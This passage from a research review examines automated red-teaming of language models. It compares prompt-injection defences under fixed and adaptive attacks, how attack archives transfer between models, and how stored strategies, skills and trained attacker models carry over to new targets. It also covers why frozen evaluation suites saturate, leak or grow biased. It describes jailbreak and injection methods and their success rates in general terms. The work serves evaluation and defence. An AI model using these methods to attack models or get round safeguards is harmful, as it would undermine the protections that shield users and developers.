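*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap than Rainbow Teaming does. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including three that rely on training against existing attacks. For one of these three, Meta-SecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of injections, but their evolutionary search raised it to 96%. They conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that training has given meaningful robustness only when new attacks are generated during training.

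He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign too, along with another trained defence, SecOPD, and their own complete method, PIPETTE. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check each planned action against the user's request. In the table, their fixed-attack rates are averages over five sets of injections, and their fresh-search rates come from the MAP-Elites search.

| Trained model | Fixed attacks (%) | Fresh search (%) |
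|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B, trained on Rainbow Teaming archives | 0.3 | 39 |
| Meta-SecAlign, tested by Nasr and colleagues | 2 | 96 |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama 3.1 8B), tested by He and colleagues | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| SecOPD (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.5 | 30 |
| PIPETTE (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| PIPETTE (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.5 | 5 |
| PIPETTE (gpt-oss 20B) | 2.2 | 10 |

The fresh search succeeds more often than the fixed attacks in every row, but the fixed attacks' success rates poorly predict the size of the gap. On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed attacks succeed about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the fresh search succeeds six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE.

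The gaps in He and colleagues' rows are probably too large. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 tasks but the searches on 40, which they chose because fixed attacks had succeeded there against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The same problem affects an earlier paper from the group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks.

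The two results for Meta-SecAlign, 96% and 12.5%, differ more than most of the defences do from one another. The search by He and colleagues used a small 4-billion-parameter attacking model and stopped after 248 attempts, whereas Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources. A fresh search therefore gives a lower limit on a model's vulnerability, and a small search may give a limit far below the true value. The 39% for Llama 2 has the same limitation.

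*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) comes closer to repeating Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment. The researchers fine-tuned three models on attacks generated by their search, then reran the search. The attack success rate against Granite fell from 100% to between 34% and 76%, depending on the setting. Against Qwen it fell from 49–91% to 8–31%, but against Llama by at most 3 points.

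The training had some effect even on Llama, where the second search needed two to four times as many queries. Across all three models, the number of successful prompts per goal fell by 59% to 92%. A success rate that counts a goal as reached after a single success does not reflect either change. When a second search reaches the same success rate as the first, the number of queries it needed shows whether the training made attacks harder to find.

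### Alternating search and training

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that several rounds of searching and fine-tuning would make the model even more robust. They stopped after the second search, and Samvelyan's thesis repeats the prediction without testing it. If each round covered only the attacks that the last search had found, the success rate of a fresh search might continue its fall from 92% to 39%, or it might level off as the search kept finding new types of attack. One more round of training and searching would begin to show which happens.

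Other researchers have alternated attack and training, though without quality-diversity archives. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a loop that starts each round by collecting new successful attacks against the current model. The loop then tries several training recipes and accepts an update only if safety improves while the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests. Attack success rates fell from 82% for the previous version of the model to 14% for the new one on one test, and from 65% to 32% on another. The developer also isolates hazardous knowledge in parts of the new version's network and removes those parts before release, so the rounds of training may not account for the whole drop.

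Each round's training mixture can include attacks from earlier rounds, so that the model doesn't forget how to refuse them while it learns to refuse new ones. An archive could serve the same purpose even when replaying it no longer finds failures.

The attacker can also learn continuously alongside the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports 17.33% more improvement in safety from this joint training than from training against a static attacker. When only the attacker learned, its attacks collapsed into a few tight clusters. He and colleagues found a similar result with RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both attack a frozen model. A frozen model never learns to resist the first trick that works, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another. PIPETTE-Red also attacks a frozen model, but its dictionary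 makes old tricks less rewarding, much as a model that learned to resist them would.

Joint training also produces stronger attackers. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), an attacking model rewrote the same 1,125 basic prompts after each stage of training, and the researchers tested the rewritten prompts on three fixed models. Over 16 stages, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 68% on Qwen3-8B, from 13% to 32% on a DeepSeek model and from 60% to 90% on an Nvidia model. *MTSA* (2025) found a similar rise for attacks spread over several messages. These results fit the idea that harder source models produce stronger attacks, although the attackers also improved simply by training for longer. Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment would allow a cleaner test because it produced archives from the same model before and after safety training. Replaying both archives on other models would show whether attacks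 from the harder source transfer better.

OpenAI has used joint training at the largest scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that models overfit to the patterns in fixed collections of attacks because the collections are too small. They trained an attacker against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. OpenAI had used earlier versions of this attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. The final version still found working attacks against all GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5, including those trained with earlier versions. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which was the company's most robust model against prompt injections at the time.

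Alternating between attacks and training may become harder as it succeeds. He and colleagues ran only one round of PIPETTE, and they point out that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained model. But their trained models resisted most attacks even after 250 attempts, so a new attacker might find too few successes to learn from. A quality-diversity search can still make progress before any attack succeeds if its judge compares responses, as Rainbow Teaming's does, because the judge can pick which of two failed attacks came closer.

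## Can a frozen archive serve as a fixed evaluation suite?

A frozen archive can serve as a fixed suite for comparing two versions of a model and for catching old failures that return. It is a poor basis for ranking different models if it was built by attacking one of them. Any suite also becomes less informative as models improve, its prompts leak into training data, and attackers change their methods.

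### The source model comes last

The transfer matrix from Samvelyan and colleagues shows how much a ranking can depend on the suite. Llama 2-chat is the most robust of the five models when the prompts come from Mistral's archives (1% succeed) and the least robust when they come from its own (95%). Treating each source model's archives as a separate suite gives four different rankings:

| Source of the suite | Models from most to least robust |
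|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o, Vicuna, Mistral |
| Vicuna | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o, then Mistral and Vicuna tied |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2, GPT-4o, Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2 |

Every source model comes last on its own suite, although Vicuna ties with Mistral. A developer who wanted a flattering result could therefore pick a suite evolved against a competitor's model.

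Leaving each source model out of its own row makes the rankings agree much better. Llama 2 then comes first wherever it appears, and GPT-4o and the two Llama models always come ahead of Mistral and Vicuna. The only pairs that still change places are Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and Mistral and Vicuna.

Pooling the four suites doesn't remove the bias. The average attack success rate is 43% for Llama 3 and 42% for GPT-4o, so the two look equally robust. But a quarter of the pooled prompts come from searches against Llama 3, and none from searches against GPT-4o. On the archives from the other three models, Llama 3 averages 28% and GPT-4o 34%. That gap is small, given how much archives from the same source vary, but pooling clearly makes a source model look less robust relative to other models. A fair comparison of two models uses only archives evolved against neither. With many models to rank, it is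 simpler to evolve the archives against models that will never appear in the ranking.

### The same bias in older test sets

Researchers found this problem in ordinary language tests before anyone built attack archives. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied tests made harder using an "adversary" model. One technique is to delete questions from an existing test that are easy for the adversary. They applied it to four tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and ranked all 18 models on every filtered test.

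As intended, stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for nearly every model. But a model usually fell several places in the ranking when the adversary had the same pretrained base, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the evaluated models separately from the adversaries, so the bias depended on sharing a base model, not on sharing the same trained copy. An attack archive might likewise disadvantage later models built on the same base as its source. Sharing a base isn't always enough for attacks to transfer, though, since Vicuna's archives hardly work on Llama 2-chat.

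Another technique is closer to an attack search. People write questions while the adversary answers them, trying to find ones it gets wrong. In one dataset built this way, the adversary was RoBERTa-large for two of the three rounds. It scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues caution that too few such datasets exist for firm conclusions.

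In the filtering experiments, the models' ranking was unstable even among those unrelated to the adversary. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. When all the scores are within a few points, the ranking depends on a small number of questions.

Filtering with strong adversaries also left more questions whose correct answer human annotators had disagreed about. An attack search tends to do something similar because it keeps whatever its judge scores as harmful, including borderline responses and the judge's mistakes, so it would make sense to have people check a suite's prompts before freezing it. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several adversaries at once, which might reduce the bias against any one of them, but they expect this to take more resources and to leave the disputed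 questions in place.

### A suite built from four models

*Jailbreak Distillation*, from researchers at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, applies the idea of several adversaries to safety tests. It builds a suite in four steps:

1. Take 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run published attack methods on these requests against four small open "development" models (Llama 2-chat 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B), and pool the resulting prompts.
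3. Count how many of the four development models each prompt succeeds on.
4. Select 500 prompts with the help of these counts, and freeze them.

The researchers tried several selection rules. "Rank by success" takes the prompts that succeed on the most development models. "Best per goal" cycles through the 200 requests, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each, until it has 500. A combined rule takes the best prompt for each request, then fills the other 300 places by success alone.

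They then ran each suite on models that had played no part in building it, and measured three main qualities. If there are m such models,

effectiveness = sum of their attack success rates ÷ m

separability = pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap ÷ all pairs

coverage = requests with at least one prompt in the suite ÷ all requests.

Coverage here counts requests, not filled cells as it does for an archive. The main experiment used ten models, which form 45 pairs, so each pair accounts for 2.2 percentage points of separability.

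| Suite of single-message prompts | Effectiveness | Separability | Pairs separated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Combined rule | 80.3% | 75.6% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

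Ranking by success finds by far the most failures, but it separates fewer pairs of models than HarmBench's plain requests do. When most prompts work on most models, the scores bunch near the top. Here, the fifth, sixth and eighth most robust of the ten models had attack success rates of 90.2%, 93.8% and 97.4%. Ranking by success also drops 45 of the 200 requests. The best-per-goal rule is 8.5 points less effective, but it separates six more pairs and covers every request.

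Selecting prompts by success may not help rank models at all, because 500 prompts drawn at random from the pool separated 39 pairs of models, more than any selected suite did. A prompt distinguishes models when it succeeds on some and fails on others, which is less likely if it has already succeeded on all four development models. A high success rate is therefore useful to a developer looking for failures, but a lower rate is acceptable for comparing models.

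### Is that suite biased?

The success-ranked suite worked well on models that were not used to build it. The researchers tested it on 13 of these, including newer and larger relatives of the development models, reasoning models, models from other families, and models specialised for tasks such as coding. On ten of the 13, the attack success rate was higher than the average for the development models. In the Rainbow Teaming matrix, by contrast, source models were most vulnerable to their own archives. The difference may be partly because the development models include Llama 2-chat, which is unusually cautious and lowers their average.

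The paper reports that attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on all 13 models, including OpenAI's o1. However, one of its tables gives a 7% success rate for an evaluated version of Llama 3 that had been hardened against attacks, so some models can resist even prompts chosen to work widely.

To test for bias, they removed one family from the development models, rebuilt the suite and looked at how that family's other members scored.

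| Model evaluated | Family removed | ASR before | ASR after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th, then 6th |
| Hardened Llama 3 8B | Llama | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st, then 1st |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th, then 4th |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th, then 8th |

They report no evidence of significant bias. The changes are small, but all four models looked slightly safer once related development models were removed, as a small bias would predict. But removing development models also makes the selection less effective, which would lower success rates against every model. Reporting the change for unrelated models would separate these explanations. Success rates against three of the four models are also so close to 100% that even a substantial bias would barely show.

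The test also covers models related to the development models, not the development models. In the Rainbow Teaming matrix, the source model had the largest penalty. *Jailbreak Distillation* avoids that penalty by leaving the source models out of the comparison, and anyone who freezes an archive can do the same.

The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed how they built the suite. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. Doubling the suite to 1,000 prompts gave a τ of 0.956, meaning that one of the 45 pairs of models switched order. The hardest test, rebuilding the suite without any of the original prompts, gave 0.822, with 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order.

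### What carries over to quality-diversity archives

None of these attacks came from a quality-diversity archive. The suite gets its variety from a list of 200 specific requests and several attack methods, not from a grid of harm types and styles as an archive does. *Jailbreak Distillation* calls its definition of diversity more fine-grained than Rainbow Teaming's categories.

The selection step should carry over, because it needs only a pool of prompts and a few models to try them on. It would choose the best prompt for each cell instead of each goal. A single Rainbow Teaming archive has only one prompt per cell, but the twelve archives in the transfer matrix together have twelve. Without running new searches, researchers could test all 1,200 prompts on the four source models and keep the one in each cell that succeeds on the most models. They would then run the selected suite on other models,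 because a prompt's success on the models used to select it is partly luck.

It is uncertain how much the selection would help with the twelve archives. It raised effectiveness from 53% to 82% when the prompts came from several attack methods, but the same model wrote the prompts in all twelve archives, so they may offer less variety to choose from. An archive that keeps every successful prompt, as RainbowPlus does, would provide a larger pool.

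Keeping several prompts per cell would also make the measured success rate for each of the grid's labels more precise. With one prompt per cell, a ten-by-ten archive has only ten prompts for each attack style, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Twelve prompts per cell would give 120 for each style and reduce the margin to about 9 points, though it would be wider if prompts in the same cell closely resemble each other.

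### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

A frozen suite has one clear advantage over a fresh search. Both versions of a model receive exactly the same prompts, so a tester can compare them prompt by prompt as well as comparing their overall rates. Suppose the bookshop replaces its chatbot and sends 100 stored prompts to the old and new versions:

| | New version keeps the ending secret | New version gives it away |
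|---|---|---|
| Old version keeps the ending secret | 68 | 2 |
| Old version gives it away | 10 | 20 |

The attack success rate falls from 30% to 22%. If the two rates came from separate sets of prompts, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the tester could not conclude that anything had changed.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores the 88 prompts that had the same result on both versions and looks only at the 12 that changed. If the versions were equally robust, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

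2 × (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.039,

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads in 12 tosses. The same 100 prompts now give fairly good evidence of an improvement.

The calculation treats the 12 prompts as independent. If the ten improvements are all role-play prompts that share one trick, the developer may have fixed a single weakness, and the evidence is much weaker than calculated. The comparison also favours the new version if the archive came from a search against the old one. Archives evolved against an unrelated model, or against a version older than both, are safer.

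The two prompts in the top right corner may matter more than the overall result, because they worked only on the new version and the falling total would have hidden them. Programmers use regression tests to find the same kind of problem, rerunning old checks after every change to see whether something has broken.

But a changed result on a single prompt can be noise. Suppose a prompt succeeds 20% of the time on both versions. With one attempt on each, the chance that it fails on the old version and succeeds on the new one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A tester should repeat every prompt whose result changes before reporting a regression. Running the suite twice on the old version also shows how many results change when the model stays the same.

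Developers already use standing test sets in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on the company's standard safety evaluations. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, a regression that the injection result alone would not have shown.

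Standing test sets also show improvements between models. OpenAI reports that refusals on its own set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, which it had trained with new robustness techniques.

A regression test also needs a rule for when to act. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) recommend tracking the three kinds of prompt manipulation and the three kinds of content with the highest attack success rates. They recommend holding a release for review if any of these rates rises by more than 3 percentage points.

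They chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error, 2.1 points, in their single-message results. That margin is calculated over all 2,006 prompts they sent to each model. For a category with only 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, it would be about 6 points, so a 3-point change could easily be noise. A paired test on the category's prompts would make better use of the same data.

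### Why suites age

Scale AI took unusual care to avoid source bias in its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, but still marked it as deprecated in January 2025. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote the 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting any model. The person who selected the prompts had not seen any model's responses. The team had trained mostly on three models, and Scale AI acknowledged that this familiarity might help or hurt those models' scores.

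#### Saturation

A suite is saturated when scores are so close to 0% or 100% that it no longer distinguishes models. Saturation is now a practical problem for small attack suites because the strongest models rarely fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports single-attempt success rates for attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At similar rates, a 100-prompt archive would produce about one successful attack on one model and six on the other. Two equally robust models would differ by that much about one time in eight.

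Allowing more attempts is one way to delay saturation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes prompt-injection benchmark results for two Claude models. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%.

A tester would need about 6,000 test cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the single-attempt difference, but only about 460 for the 15-attempt difference. The total number of attempts is roughly the same (460 × 15 = 6,900), so this saves no computing, but needing fewer prompts is useful because a frozen archive has a limited stock of them. The benchmark could still distinguish between developers' models, since Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic, had a 15-attempt rate of 16.5%.

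Tests can also saturate at the top. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could conduct influence campaigns with its safeguards removed, and the score was high enough to fall in a range the company treats as a warning. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people. A suite of attack prompts that succeed on nearly every model has the same problem, as the scores above 90% in *Jailbreak Distillation* show.

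#### Leakage into training data

A public suite's prompts can end up in a model's training data, even if the developer didn't intend it. The model may then refuse those prompts without becoming equally robust to other attacks, so its score would overstate its safety.

To help detect whether a later model has learned the published prompts, an evaluator could build two suites in the same way, publish one and keep the other hidden. A model that resists the public suite much better than the hidden one has probably learned the public prompts. The two suites will differ somewhat by chance, so the evaluator should first measure that difference by running both on models released before publication.

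Comparing a public archive with its hidden twin would mainly detect memorised wording. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on twelve archives, the attack success rate fell almost to zero on the three held-out archives too. If the twelve had been public and the three hidden, the comparison would not have revealed that the model had trained on the public ones.

#### New forms of attack

A suite can also become outdated when attackers change their methods. A Rainbow Teaming archive stores single messages, but real attackers can reply to a refusal, change their story and build up to a request gradually. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with both kinds of attack, using 2,006 single messages per model and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations in total. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the models, ordered by the single-message result.

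| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looks far weaker than Gemini 3 Pro in the single-message test. In conversation, however, it has the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models, and Gemini 3 Pro has the second highest. Nova 2 Lite and Grok are almost equal on single messages but 80 points apart in conversation. A buyer could not predict either result from a frozen suite of single messages.

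The two columns differ in their prompts as well as the number of messages, and the attacker in conversation can adapt to each model. Conley and Chang also chose some of the single messages because they had high success rates. If those rates came from tests on particular models, source bias may have contributed to the reversal. The results show that the two tests rank models differently, but not how much of the difference comes from conversation itself.

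An evaluator can freeze a conversation by storing the original target model's replies along with the attacker's messages. *Jailbreak Distillation* did this, and its best suite of conversations was 78.1% effective and separated 36 of 45 pairs of models, close to its results with single messages. But the stored messages can't adapt to the new model's replies, so the suite tests resistance to a fixed script.

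Settings have to stay fixed as well. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its success rate in conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%. If such a setting also changed between two versions being compared, its effect could look like progress or a regression.

### Private and renewable suites

Keeping the prompts private slows leakage. Gray Swan withholds its benchmark items to keep them out of training data and publishes only the scores and methods. However, outsiders can't check private items for mistakes, such as the harmless requests presented as harmful that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a public set. The prompts also aren't fully private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there.

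Private suites can also make different developers' results impossible to compare. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection disclosures of four developers and found that they used different tests. Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 from an external benchmark, an automated attack tool and an internal browser test with 129 environments, while OpenAI relied on an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. A developer can use an internal suite to compare versions of its own models, but ranking models from several companies requires one outside evaluator to run the same private suite on all of them.

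Even a private suite saturates, so it needs new attacks. Gray Swan gets them from public competitions in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one competition, held with government institutes and several developers, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of them. A later competition, in November 2026, produced 157,308 successful attacks from 5.7 million attempts. People still succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the most robust model, compared with 11.4% on the least robust.

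Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, based on earlier competition results, that static benchmarks create a false sense of security because their behaviours and attacks are predefined and don't adapt. Between 15% and 50% of the competition attacks also worked on other models. This supports the warning about low scores on a fixed set, but a fixed suite of such attacks would also find real failures for a while.

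Public records from 2026 contain clearer evidence of evaluators adding to their test suites than of retiring them. In February, Anthropic tested a model on "experimental, higher-difficulty" sets of harmful and benign requests as well as on its standard ones. By December, Gray Swan was publishing results from version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark. Running both old and new sets, as Anthropic did, lets evaluators compare a model with earlier ones and still have harder tests on which to measure further progress.

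An automated search could make this kind of renewal easier. The rebuilt suite in *Jailbreak Distillation* ranked models in nearly the same order as the original, although the two shared no prompts. Adding development models or attack methods also made the paper's suites more effective. A quality-diversity search could also supply new prompts if run with new random seeds and newer source models.

The evaluator would need to run the old and new suites on the same group of models before switching. Suppose 4% of the old suite's attacks succeed against a model, and 9% of the new suite's attacks succeed against its successor. From these results alone, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the successor is weaker or the new suite is harder. If 12% of the new suite's attacks succeed against the older model, the successor has probably improved.

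The old prompts can still serve as a regression test after the new suite replaces them for ranking models. Developers want the attack success rate on a regression test to be near zero, and that low baseline makes a returning failure easy to see. The evaluator should also store every response so that a new judge can rescore the old results and keep them comparable if the original judge becomes unavailable.

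## Do stored strategies carry over better than stored prompts?

Stored strategies probably carry over better than stored prompts, because an attacking model can use them to write new prompts for each target. But only one study compares the two directly, and it tested models that read images as well as text. Most other studies compare attacks that reuse stored strategies with attacks that have none, which shows that reuse helps but not that it works better than replaying stored prompts.

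### What a search can leave behind

Suppose the bookshop tester's search produced a prompt that asks the chatbot to play a detective and explain how a particular novel's culprit was caught. That prompt could fail at the bookshop next door just because the shop doesn't sell that novel. If the tester had stored the strategy instead ("play a character who already knows the ending"), an attacking model could apply it to any novel in the second shop and try again after a refusal.

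| What the tester keeps | How the tester uses it on a new model |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Sends them unchanged |
| Strategies or skills (written plans or programs) | Has an attacking model or program produce new prompts from them |
| A selection policy | Lets a trained network choose which strategies to try |
| A trained attacker | Has the same attacking model write new prompts |
| Seeds | Starts a new search from the old prompts and changes them |

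*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) directly compared stored strategies with stored attacks. Its system searches for strategies against vision-language models, and another model turns each strategy into pictures and text. Strategies carried over far better than finished picture-and-text attacks when the new model was more robust than the old one. Stored prompts usually do worst when moved to a more robust model, so an alternative would help most there.

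However, Li and colleagues' system can revise a failed attack up to five times after seeing the model's response. If reused strategies still got these revisions and finished attacks got a single try, the extra attempts alone could produce a large gap. A fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts.

### A policy for choosing attacks

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learned selection policy carries over. The system draws on public collections of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. A small neural network learns which combinations of request and tactic tend to succeed, and an attacking model turns the chosen combination into a prompt.

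Each policy trained for 10,000 trials against either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B, then ran for 5,000 trials against the other model without retraining. One version of the policy explores widely, while the other concentrates on what has worked. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Target model | Version | Random combinations | Policy from the other model | Policy trained on the target |
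|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Exploring | 25.2 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Concentrating | 25.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Exploring | 8.8 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Concentrating | 8.8 | 25.4 | 45.0 |

All four transferred policies beat random combinations. Zymet and colleagues calculate that the transferred policies were 56% to 119% as successful as policies trained on the target itself.

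These ratios probably overstate how well the policies transfer. The last column averages over all 10,000 training trials, including the early ones, when the policy had learned almost nothing. Suppose a local policy succeeds 10% of the time in the first half of its training and 50% in the second. Its average is 30%, so a transferred policy that also scores 30% would seem to have lost nothing, although the fully trained local policy does much better. To correct for this, the researchers could freeze each policy after training and run it for another 5,000 trials on its own target.

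Zymet and colleagues also note that transfer from Mistral to Llama 3 gave the larger proportional gain, up to 2.9 times the random rate compared with 2.2 times in the other direction. They suggest that training on an easy model can reveal weaknesses in a harder one. But the random rate on Mistral was already 25.2%, so it could have risen at most fourfold, while the rate on Llama 3 could have risen elevenfold. In percentage points, the best transferred policy gained more on Mistral (30) than on Llama 3 (17).

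Still, a policy learned on Mistral nearly tripled the success rate on a model that was much harder to attack. In the Rainbow Teaming matrix, prompts evolved against Mistral rarely worked on either Llama model. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the contrast only suggests that strategies carry over better than prompts.

The policy may also have carried over partly because it learned which topics models' safeguards are weak on. It chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, and the concentrating version narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics. Knowing the weak topics would help a tester who wants many successes, but not one who has to fill every row of a grid. Running the transferred policy on a fixed list of requests, so that it could choose only the tactic, would show how much of its success on new models comes from its choice of tactics.

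### Skills in new surroundings and on new models

In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) store the lessons of a search in a short document they call a skill. The skill specifies which of seven attack tools an attacking agent should try first and how it should proceed after a failure. They evolved a skill against the model MiniMax-M2.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then used it against the same model in OpenAI's Codex.

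| Attack on MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 63.2% |
| Attacking agent with no skill | 80.8% |
| Skill evolved in Claude Code | 90.5% |
| Skill evolved in Codex | 92.8% |

The transferred skill produced about four fifths of the improvement of a skill evolved for Codex. The remaining gap of 2.3 points is well within the margin of error for 280 test cases. But the test changed only the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and run commands, so it doesn't show whether the skill would work on another model. Zhang and colleagues measure their tools again for each combination of model and harness because a strategy that suits one combination may not suit another.

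Skills can also overfit, even when they are written as general advice. In one of their other experiments, a late revision raised the skill's score on the validation cases from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered its score on the test cases from 28.8 to 20.8. The revised skill concentrated on two tools instead of trying many.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on new models. Each skill is a program that carries out a whole attack, including any searching or conversation it needs. The researchers turned 47 published attacks into skills, which a coding agent revised and combined using results from four development models. The researchers then froze the skills and ran a selection of them on 50 new requests.

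On three models that had played no part in the evolution, the evolved skills succeeded 64.6% of the time on average, and the original ones 37.5%. Separating the models gives a less even picture:

| Model tested | Original skills | Evolved skills |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four development models | 39% | 85% |
| MiniMax M3 (unseen) | 40% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (unseen) | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (unseen) | 46% | 45% |

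The full benefit carried over to MiniMax M3, much of it to GLM-5.3 Flash, and none to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Gemini, one skill fell from 96.5% during development to 12%, while another rose from 78% to 84% and became the best evolved skill. Ma and colleagues conclude that a tester should keep several skills, since the best one on the development models may not be best on a new model.

In another test, a coding agent could choose among the skills, rewrite them and respond to failures, with at most ten queries to the target model per request. It succeeded on 100% of 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Sol and Sonnet, it succeeded more often with one query than any of the three rival systems did with ten.

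The result on Sol may be partly due to the use of a close relative, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a development model. The agent could also learn more about each target than the query limit implies, because it carried experience over from one request to the next. By the last request, it could draw on the results of up to 490 earlier queries.

A smaller test on Gemini shows how much the skills themselves contributed. On 20 requests, the agent succeeded on 25% with no skills, 50% with the original skills and 75% with the full set. The improvement from no skills to the full set is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the original and full sets could be, because it is only five requests.

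### Trained attackers

An attacking model can also store what it has learned in its weights. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small model to write prompt injections against a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra. They then used it without further training on six models it had never attacked. With ten attempts per test case, its success rate ranged from 21.8% of cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before training, its rate had never exceeded 0.2%.

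A trained attacker can also keep working after an update. Yin and colleagues trained theirs further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, where it reached a success rate of 82.3%. Without retraining, it still reached 73.9% on version 1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection. Most stored prompts do much worse on a later version, but the attacker wrote ten new injections for each case, and the study didn't replay its old ones for comparison.

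*Genesis* (2025), which attacks AI agents that browse the web, likewise found that a strategy library built with one language model usually worked much better than no library when used with another.

### Why the results are harder to compare between models

When a tester replays stored prompts, every model receives the same text. With a stored strategy s, an attacker A writes the text, and the success rate on model M becomes

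p(s, A, M) = Σ P(A writes x, given s) × P(x succeeds on M), over all prompts x.

The rate therefore depends on how well the attacker carries out the strategy. If the attacker also reads M's responses and tries again, its later prompts depend on those responses, so two models face different tests. A model may score worse because it is weaker, or because its refusals give the attacker more useful hints.

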